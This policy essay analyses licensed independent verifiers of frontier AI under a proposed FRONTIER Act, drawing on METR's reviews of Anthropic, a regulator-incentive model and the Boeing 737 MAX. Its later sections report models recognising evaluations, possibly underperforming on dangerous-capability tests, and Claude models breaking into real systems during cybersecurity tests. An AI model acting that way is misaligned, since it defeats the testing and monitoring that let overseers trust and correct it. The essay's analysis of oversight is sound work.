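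The market gives product-testing laboratories good reasons to be accurate. A large laboratory has thousands of clients and can afford to lose a difficult one. If the laboratory certifies a heater that catches fire, people may find out within months, and investigators can examine the wreckage and test another heater from the same factory. Retailers, insurers and local electrical inspectors then have reasons to distrust the laboratory's mark.

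This evidence is weaker than New York's, because nobody can observe how safe the same equipment would have been with only two laboratories. Still, frontier AI mostly lacks the conditions that make the success believable. There are few models, and certifiers have no agreed test for whether a model is acceptable. A dangerous weakness may stay hidden until someone exploits it, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times.

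Another team can quickly and cheaply check some parts of an IVO's work, such as whether a developer encrypts its model weights or whether a known attack still defeats its safeguards. Competition over these tasks could well produce faster and cheaper tests, but it is a much riskier way to improve the final judgement on whether the safeguards are adequate.

### The model of a market with vigilant incentives

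Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, ask what a government should pay private regulators to do. In their model, which starts from Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets the payments, private regulators decide how well to inspect, and AI companies decide how safely to work.

Companies race to develop a new capability. A company that skips safety work moves faster and usually wins the prize, but it risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If a regulator catches a company skipping safety work, that company has to slow down. The interesting cases are those where each company does better by taking risks, even though everyone would be better off if all the companies were safe.

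A good regulator spends one unit of money on better staff and tools, and in the main example it catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A poor regulator saves the money and catches nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before they decide how to behave. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only under a good regulator.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways of paying the regulators. A "bounty" pays only when a regulator catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulator's profits are as follows:

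| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant incentive, good regulator | Vigilant incentive, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it finds nothing, earns no bounty and loses money. A bigger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator still wouldn't collect it. The vigilant incentive pays a good regulator for deterring companies and makes a bad one return its payment.

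The researchers then simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whoever is earning more. Bounties lead to poor regulators and unsafe companies. Vigilant incentives produce many good regulators, but the improvement isn't permanent. If companies drift into being safe all the time, a poor regulator earns more than a good one, as the first row of the table shows. Regulators then tend to copy the poor ones, and unsafe behaviour can return.

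An overseer could create a bounty by accident if it ranked IVOs by how many weaknesses they reported and the ranking helped them win work. An IVO whose clients had fixed their problems would then look worse than one whose clients hadn't. Bova and colleagues warn that bounties could also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent problems.

The FRONTIER Act's threat of revocation resembles a vigilant incentive, since an IVO keeps its income unless the Under Secretary finds that its work has failed. But in the model, the government always discovers a miss. Suppose instead that it discovered one with probability q, and that companies behaved safely only under a good regulator. A poor regulator would then expect to keep 1.2 × (1 − q), while a good one would still earn 0.2, so good work would be more profitable only if q were above 83%. In general, the payment would have to exceed the extra cost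 of good inspection divided by q. If the government discovered one miss in ten, it would have to pay more than ten times that cost.

The model also matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators they think will evaluate them favourably. Their result therefore supports having an overseer assign and pay certifiers more than it supports a market in which developers choose them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) uses a similar method with users as a third population. It finds that rewarding regulators that do a good job can sustain some trustworthy development, provided the system isn't too risky to use.

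Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The regulator deters more of the dangerous behaviour because it never cuts back on inspection. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, since the regulator would also slow companies down when the risks are low enough to be worth taking. But they accept that this advantage of the market matters less when much of the harm would fall on people outside the companies, as it would in a pandemic.

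### Too few developers to support a market

The FRONTIER Act would cover far fewer than fifty companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named four developers that would have faced audits twice a year under the June draft: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the July bill, said it focuses on a "handful of companies". A few others, such as Meta, might also be large enough to need an IVO.

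Suppose there are six such developers, and each pays its IVO $40 million a year. An IVO spends $50 million a year on experts and tools however many clients it has, plus $10 million on each client. Each client therefore contributes $30 million towards the fixed costs, so an IVO needs at least two clients to cover them.

| IVOs in the market | Clients each | Yearly profit per IVO | Yearly profit after losing one client |
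|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $130 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 3 | $40 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 2 | $10 million | Loss of $20 million |

With three IVOs, any developer could put its IVO out of business by leaving. The developer wouldn't need to threaten to leave, because the IVO can work that out itself.

These fixed costs make honesty harder to sustain than in the earlier leniency calculation, where an IVO with three clients stayed honest if the chance of detection exceeded 10%. Losing one of three clients now eliminates three-quarters of the IVO's profit, so if strictness again adds 30 percentage points to the risk of losing a client, the chance of detection must exceed 22.5%. An IVO with two clients would lose its whole business if it lost either one, which raises the threshold to 30%. A third IVO would therefore give developers more choice but make every IVO more dependent on each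 of its clients.

A single IVO would be the most secure financially, but it would have little reason to invent better tests. The overseer would have no other IVO to compare it with and would find it almost impossible to remove. With two IVOs, the overseer could revoke one's licence, but the other would have to take on three more developers at short notice and would probably hire people from the IVO that had just failed. Large American companies have had a similar shortage of auditors since Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the main firms from five to four.

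The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives doesn't deal well with a shortage of IVOs. Read literally, the bill would give every very large developer one year to hire an IVO, starting as soon as a single IVO had room for one client. It also sets no period for a developer to replace an IVO that loses its licence, though the licensing rules could add one. Without such a period, the Under Secretary would have to choose between leaving a bad IVO in place and putting its clients in breach of the law.

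IVOs could find other work with smaller developers, which will need yearly audits, and with companies that may want an assessment before they buy an AI system. Hadfield and Clark imagine private regulators licensed in many countries, which would let the regulators spread their costs more widely. This would help most if foreign governments brought in new developers or paid for separate tests. If those governments only accepted a report on the same six American companies, the IVOs would gain no clients.

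The overseer could also pay a second IVO to do back-checks. The second IVO would then have an income no developer could take away, and it would already know the models if it had to replace the first. The bill provides no funding for this, but it seems a better way to keep a substitute available than licensing a third IVO and hoping it finds enough clients.

### Would Ball's safeguard or a yearly report help?

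To counter a race to the bottom, Ball proposes that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection from lawsuits if the certifier loses its licence. He imagines companies A and B, both certified by C, the most lenient private regulator. If B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm and C loses its licence, A loses its protection too. A therefore has a reason to avoid C, or at least to care how strictly C treats B.

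This safeguard gives developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely revocation is. Suppose leniency saves A $50 million a year. If C has a 2% chance each year of losing its licence, like the lax certifier in the earlier example about disasters, the safeguard deters A only if losing its protection would cost more than $2.5 billion. The loss might be that large after a catastrophe, but that is less likely if A can get a new certificate from another certifier a few weeks later, before anyone has sued.

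The safeguard could also encourage the crowding it is supposed to prevent. The government can revoke C's licence without much disruption if only A uses C, but if five of the six developers use it, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including developers that had done nothing wrong. A government might well hesitate to do that, and developers would know this, so in a small market the most popular certifier could be their safest choice even if everyone suspected it was lax.

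Ball calls his safeguard a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct. It would work better alongside smaller penalties, such as a fine for the certifier or a ban on taking new clients. The government could also let a developer keep its protection if a back-check found its safety measures adequate. Careful developers would then have less to fear from revocation, and the government would have less reason to avoid using it.

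The FRONTIER Act instead relies on information. Its July text requires the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to report every year on the market for IVOs. The report must cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are from the AI industry. GAO must also recommend ways to protect that independence.

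An outside review by GAO is useful because the Under Secretary may be reluctant to admit that the licensing system has produced only one credible IVO. But the first report is due a year after the bill becomes law, possibly before any IVO has a licence. GAO would also have no power to act on what it found. And the bill doesn't require GAO to check whether the IVOs' findings are accurate, so a market with five lax IVOs could look healthier than one with two strict ones.

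GAO could still make the report much more useful by recording how much of each IVO's income comes from its largest client, how often back-checks contradict each IVO, and how many developers change IVOs within a year of a harsh report. With so few developers, two or three switches wouldn't prove that anyone was shopping for leniency. But if every developer that switched moved to the same IVO, the Under Secretary would know whose work to back-check next.

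## Can an outside certifier see enough to judge?

A back-check probably won't correct a mistaken finding if the second certifier sees no more than the first one did, because both would have the same gaps in their evidence. So even an honest, well-paid IVO with nothing to fear from its client can get the answer wrong if the developer doesn't show it enough.

Suppose a developer says its new model won't help an amateur make a toxin. A certifier could ask for the model and attack it for two weeks, which would show whether the safeguards on that version stop those attacks. The certifier needs the developer's deployment records to learn whether customers get the same version. It needs to see internal systems and talk to the people who use them to learn whether employees can switch the safeguards off. It also has to examine the developer's security, because a thief who copies the model's weights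 can run the model without the developer's filters.

The evidence in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was similarly mixed. Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting on their own. METR considered tests, searches for unwanted goals, the models' behaviour in ordinary use, and the safeguards around them. But Anthropic had assembled the case, and METR said at the time that its own review practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

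### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides at the lower levels, but take less on trust and examine more of the company at the higher ones.

| Level | What the certifier relies on | What it can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
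|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the developer | Mainly what one system is like | Best existing practice; recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the developer's own statements | How well the company as a whole manages its risks | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions than at AAL-2 | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
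| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to expose a deceptive developer | That the developer is not hiding anything important | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer says it always tests a model for dangerous abilities before employees start to use it. At AAL-1, a certifier might read the test results for one model and conclude that the company tested that model. At AAL-2, it might interview staff, compare the dates in internal records, and conclude that the company normally tests first. At AAL-3, it might search the company's systems itself instead of reading extracts that the company selected. At AAL-4, it would have to be confident that there is no secret model, which probably means accounting for how all the company's chips have been used.

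Several of the paper's listed authors work for organisations that assess models or products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, or that campaign for outside verification, such as Fathom, so they might be expected to recommend more auditing. But Brundage and colleagues also accept that nobody can yet deliver the top two levels, even though admitting this could make audits harder to sell.

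It also means that every finding available today assumes the developer is not engaged in serious deception. A certificate should state that assumption. Heavy penalties for lying to a certifier would make the assumption safer, but they only work if someone eventually discovers the lie.

### What METR saw in 2026

METR's work with Anthropic is the best evidence so far of how access helps an outside reviewer. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

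METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests also suggested that the model couldn't automate a key field, as did the lack of public reports of it doing so. Anthropic planned changes to its report in response, and METR published its reviews of both versions.

The October review covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on the company's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it, and much less because of the safeguards or the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling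 out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A yes-or-no certificate would have to reduce this finding of low risk to a "yes". Readers would miss the most important part, that the main reason for the low risk will disappear as the models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader who saw only the public version would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring.

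METR had much more information for its November assessment, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access included data on training, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

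In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasons for this conclusion.

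| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about fifteen staff interviews |
| Who granted access | Anthropic | Anthropic, which could refuse individual requests |
| Anthropic's power over publication | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| How Anthropic used that power | No veto and no redactions | Redacted most of the strongest evidence |

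METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Taking no payment removes the incentive to please a paying client, but METR still needed Anthropic's permission to do the work. An evaluator that hopes to return next year has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. A legal right of access, like the one the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs, would weaken that reason.

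The access did reveal things that the public could not have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with what it told METR. Publicly, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

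Preparing for an outside review can also help a developer find its own mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering material for METR later found a set of transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. If an IVO had only asked for a list of incidents in July, it would have received an honest but incomplete answer.

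### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything a certifier sees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious people, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, accepted that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing those details could be dangerous.

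METR has sometimes agreed with Anthropic about redactions. In March, METR (2026) judged, with one reservation, that disclosing five passages missing from the public version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 would harm the company somewhat and tell the public little. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few noted exceptions. That pilot was about AI agents acting without permission inside the companies, whereas the November assessment was about how to build better models faster, which is the information a competitor would most want.

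The security worry is also realistic, since a certifier with three clients would hold the secrets of three rivals. According to METR (2026), it had two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

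These arguments are stronger against publishing information than against showing it to a certifier. As Brundage and colleagues suggest, a developer can let two members of the certifier's team read its most sensitive documents on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted secure computing environments for outside evaluations.

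Secrecy causes a further problem in AI safety evaluation that it doesn't cause in financial auditing, where the methods are established. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers can't check their methods for flaws or build on them.

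METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Every certifier should have that right, since using it reveals no secrets. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but said that readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". An overseer would help if it could read the full evidence and employed people who understand it.

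### When the model suspects a test

More access to a model is less useful if the model behaves differently when tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

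Given the 96% figure, a certifier can't assume that the model would behave the same way if it weren't suspicious, though the figure doesn't show that suspicion made it behave better. The model may behave well either way, but its behaviour during a test it suspects is a test isn't good evidence of that.

Suppose an IVO puts a model through 1,000 scenarios and it never misbehaves. By the same calculation as for disasters, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.3%. If the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 960 of the scenarios and the IVO counts only the other 40, the upper bound rises to about 7%. This is probably too pessimistic, since the 960 scenarios provide some evidence, but the IVO has no good way to measure how much. The model might also have suspected a test in some of the 40 without showing it.

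A model that always suspects a test might behave well in much of its ordinary work. The danger is a situation that no tester could plausibly fake, such as one where the model has controlled a real company's servers for a month.

A model could also become less careful if it believes that it is only being tested. In all four incidents that Anthropic described, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

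A related problem is that a model could perform below its ability on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK institute about how audits, monitoring and investigations of AI systems may become harder.

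A certificate based only on tests therefore deserves less trust than it did when models rarely detected them. The certifier also needs evidence from outside the tests, such as logs of real use, training records, and reports of past incidents. Developers are especially reluctant to share customers' conversations and training methods, so test awareness makes the dispute over access more important.

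### A score of 96% at Jensen Farms

Even a certifier that sees everything it asks for can assess the wrong thing. In late July 2011, an auditor spent about four hours at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, and rated its packing shed "superior", with a score of 96 out of 100. About a week later, people who had eaten the farm's cantaloupes began to fall ill with listeriosis, a bacterial infection. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention eventually counted 147 cases and 33 deaths.

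The auditor looked at the farm's practices and paperwork but did not test the melons or the equipment for bacteria. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 39 swabs in the shed that September, 13 contained the outbreak bacteria. The farm had recently installed second-hand equipment designed for potatoes, which was hard to clean, and washed the melons in water without disinfectant. The auditor noted the lack of disinfectant in the report, but the farm still scored 96 points. Federal guidance recommended using disinfectant but did not require it.

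None of this required a bribe or a false entry. The score measured how well the farm followed a checklist, while shops and their customers wanted to know whether the melons were safe to eat. The case shows that a farm can score highly and still sell a deadly product when the audit never measures the hazard. We can't infer from one disaster how often food audits miss contamination, because nobody investigates the farms where nothing went wrong.

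The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, which checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, could fail in the same way. Suppose the framework promises to test each model for help with 20 known toxins, and the auditor confirms that the developer ran all 20 tests and reported the results correctly. The developer would pass even if the model could help someone design a new toxin.

The AI audit has another weakness that the farm audit didn't have, because the developer writes the checklist and can change it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's latest safety framework dropped a commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the changes were necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, an auditor who checks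 only compliance will apply the new rules as soon as they take effect.

METR's May review is a good example of the alternative to compliance auditing. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had written a risk assessment and surveyed its staff. METR also evaluated the survey and decided that it wasn't good enough to support the conclusion.

Compliance audits are still useful because they can catch a company that breaks its promises. Two auditors with the same documents should also usually agree, which makes back-checks much easier. Judgements of adequacy are harder to repeat, as the earlier example of two IVOs with different views of a pandemic's probability showed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors check a company's practices against its own policies, the law and the industry's best practices, so that a weak framework doesn't become the only standard. The certificate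 should report compliance and adequacy separately, because it is much more useful to learn that a company followed its rules but the auditor thinks they are too weak than to see an average score.

### How long a finding stays true

The August risk report covered models as they stood on 15 July. METR published its review of the misalignment section 97 days later and its review of the automated research section 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The reviews were still useful checks on the company's reasoning, but a customer would have learned little from them about the newest model.

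METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as they did before October 2025. If that is right, a six-month-old finding is now about as out of date as a year-old finding was then. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly IVO reports would be frequent for a financial audit but may be slow for frontier AI.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state the conditions under which it is valid and expire automatically when one of them no longer holds. For example, an IVO's finding on cyberattacks might apply until the developer removes a particular safeguard or releases a model that beats the current one on a named hacking test. Periodic deep reviews could cover things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, while software could monitor things that change faster, such as the settings on a model that customers use.

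If every weekly change to a model ended the certifier's finding, no finding would last more than a week. But a developer could make many small changes that together matter a lot and still keep the finding if only large changes ended it. The certifier could limit this by comparing each new version with the one it originally assessed rather than with last week's version.

Someone also has to notice when a condition has failed. If the developer runs the hacking test itself, the certifier is relying on its client to report a result that ends the client's own certificate. The certifier should be able to run at least a few of the important tests at any time without notice.

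### Scarce expertise and the British roadmap

METR's November assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and answered one question about one developer. Suppose an IVO's assessment covered four such questions, and six developers each needed two assessments a year. At the same rate, the work would take about 1,340 person-weeks a year, or about 30 full-time people. METR mostly used existing records, so running new tests might take five times as many people, or about 150.

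That isn't many people, but they need to understand how developers train frontier models, and most people who do could earn more by working for a developer. Subcontracting helps with specialised subjects like biology, but less with questions like misalignment, where the best experts still disagree about how to measure the risk.

Britain has thought about how to build up such a profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers companies that check all kinds of AI, from hiring software to chatbots, and estimates that the British industry employs 12,500 people. Firms told the government that they struggled to recruit people with the right mix of skills, and that clients were often unwilling to share the information they needed. The government compared three ways to improve the quality of the work:

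- Professionalisation would set standards for individual assessors and eventually certify or register those who met them.
- Process certification would put a quality mark on a particular method, such as a bias audit.
- Accreditation would apply to whole firms.

The government chose to start with professionalisation and judged that the market was "not yet mature enough" for the other two options, certifying methods and accrediting firms, to reach their potential. Many of the technical standards for AI are new or unfinished, so certifying a method could suggest that experts agree on it when they don't. A certified method is also harder to update. The government cited an international scheme for cybersecurity products in which certification took six months to a year on average, and which many firms avoided because of the cost. It was also hard to write one set of requirements for accrediting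 firms because their services differed so much.

The UK government left the certification of individual auditors for later, and thought that setting up a regulated professional body immediately might also be premature. It began with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills assessors need and a study of what information they require. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

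The FRONTIER Act would move much faster, with licensing rules due within months. Some of the British objections apply fully to it, since an IVO's licence would imply that somebody knows how to tell an adequate assessment from a poor one. But the Act is narrower in scope than the roadmap. An overseer would have to judge only a few organisations that assess a few developers, and it could read each organisation's plan in detail instead of writing general rules for hundreds of firms. Waiting for the profession to mature also has a downside, because developers will keep releasing more capable models in the meantime.

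The overseer could avoid some of the problem by licensing IVOs for particular risks, much as OSHA recognises laboratories for particular product tests. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose grades of accreditation and endorsements for specialities. An organisation might get a full licence to judge whether a developer protects its model weights, where security experts already have established methods. For misalignment, the overseer might license it only to investigate and publish its findings, and not let it declare a model safe until the tests can support that claim.

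## How does a government overseer lose control of its certifiers?

An overseer can only license IVOs sensibly if its staff can tell good work from bad, and it can lose that ability through a series of reasonable decisions. An agency with too few engineers hands routine checks to a private body so that its own staff can concentrate on harder ones. The engineers who did the routine checks retire or take other jobs, and the agency doesn't replace them. After a few years, the harder checks depend on details that only the private body's staff have seen, so the agency hands over some of those checks too. If it then suspects the work is bad, it doesn't have the staff to do the work itself, and stopping the private body would stop the industry.

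This can happen even if nobody at the agency wants to please the industry, but it makes capture easier because officials who can't check a company's account have little basis for disputing it. The best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new American airliner before airlines can use it. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work, as do regulators in other countries, because those employees know the product best. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes how this arrangement changed.

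The FAA used to appoint individual engineers to act for it, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under a system created in 2005 and fully in place by 2009, it authorised whole companies instead. Boeing then chose and managed about 1,500 delegates of its own. Their concerns generally went through Boeing managers, who decided what to pass on to the FAA. This saved the agency's experts a lot of calls, but they also heard less about what worried the delegates.

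The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, about one for every 60 delegates, and only six of those engineers were senior. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. An international panel of regulators later found that the FAA had at first kept some safety-critical work, including documents about the flight-control software MCAS, but had then delegated that too.

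The FAA had some reason to trust the system. US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights between 2010 and 2018, which is much better evidence than any AI certifier will have for a long time. But most of those flights were on aircraft designed before the new system existed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined two Boeing models certified under the new system, the 787 and the 737 MAX. Both were grounded for months because of safety problems, though the committee accepts that delegation didn't cause all of them.

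### What Boeing's delegates knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added MCAS to compensate. If a sensor showed the nose pointing too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down when the angle was normal.

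Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a mistake. Several of its staff had reasons to doubt this, including delegates who were supposed to represent the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA heard |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Four delegates knew of this result; the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA |
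| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training; a delegate agreed | No evidence that the delegate reported the plan |
| December 2015 | A delegate asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS; colleagues largely dismissed the concern | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS, and within hours Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The officials who agreed to the removal did not know about the redesign until after the first crash |
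| June 2016 | A delegate asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Nothing |

Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Even so, no rule required Boeing to disclose the simulator result, and the committee accepts that delegates broke no rule in some of the cases where they stayed silent. Boeing disputes part of this account, and told the committee that the 2013 meeting ended with a decision to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that the decision applied inside the company, and that the same record showed a plan to describe the system differently to outsiders.

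On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the tail surface, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log.

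The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The two crashes killed 346 passengers and crew. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March.

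### Ignorance and capture at the FAA

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blames "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. But ignorance explains at least as much of the failure over MCAS, because the officials who agreed to take it out of the manual didn't know how powerful it had become. The panel of regulators thought FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had been fully informed, though the panel had the benefit of hindsight from two crashes.

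The evidence of capture is stronger for other decisions. FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply, but the committee also had documents on the individual cases.

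Boeing's 2016 survey found that 39% of the delegates who replied had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA rarely removed delegates for poor work. In one case under the older system, the FAA took more than three years to end an engineer's appointment after it first had concerns.

The FAA was also lenient with Boeing. In 2015, Boeing settled 13 FAA investigations for $12 million and agreed to pay up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Among other things, the investigations had found delegates representing Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's. Boeing's gross profit over roughly the same period was more than $80 billion. In 2019, the *Washington Post* reported that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not demanded the extra money.

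### The 2020 law and the partial return of delegation

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tried to repair the links between the FAA and the delegates. The FAA must now approve each delegate individually and assign its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems like MCAS, and can face penalties for interfering with a delegate's work. Before the FAA delegates work on a new critical system, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

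In November 2019, the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished 737 MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. These certificates mattered a great deal to Boeing's cash flow, but issuing them involved inspecting individual aircraft, and Boeing's delegates kept much of the work of checking designs.

In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The following month, an expert review required by the 2020 law found that Boeing had made retaliation against delegates harder, but that it was still possible because the company could affect their pay and job security. The FAA limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. But in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority for three years, and that September it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates every other week.

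The FAA has been able to tighten and loosen the delegation of particular tasks, which is real control. But it never withdrew the whole delegation, even after 346 deaths, and it could hardly have done so with 45 people to replace about 1,500.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Boeing employed and promoted its delegates and could lay them off, whereas an IVO would be a separate firm with its own managers. The July text before the U.S. House of Representatives also fixes the worst communication problem by requiring an IVO to report everything material directly to the Under Secretary. An IVO that knew of a result like that of the 10-second simulator test would have to report it, which a Boeing delegate had no duty to do.

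However, an IVO might know less than a delegate. Boeing's delegates at least saw the problems, but an outside assessor who visits twice a year might never hear about a bad result in one team's simulator, especially because the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers.

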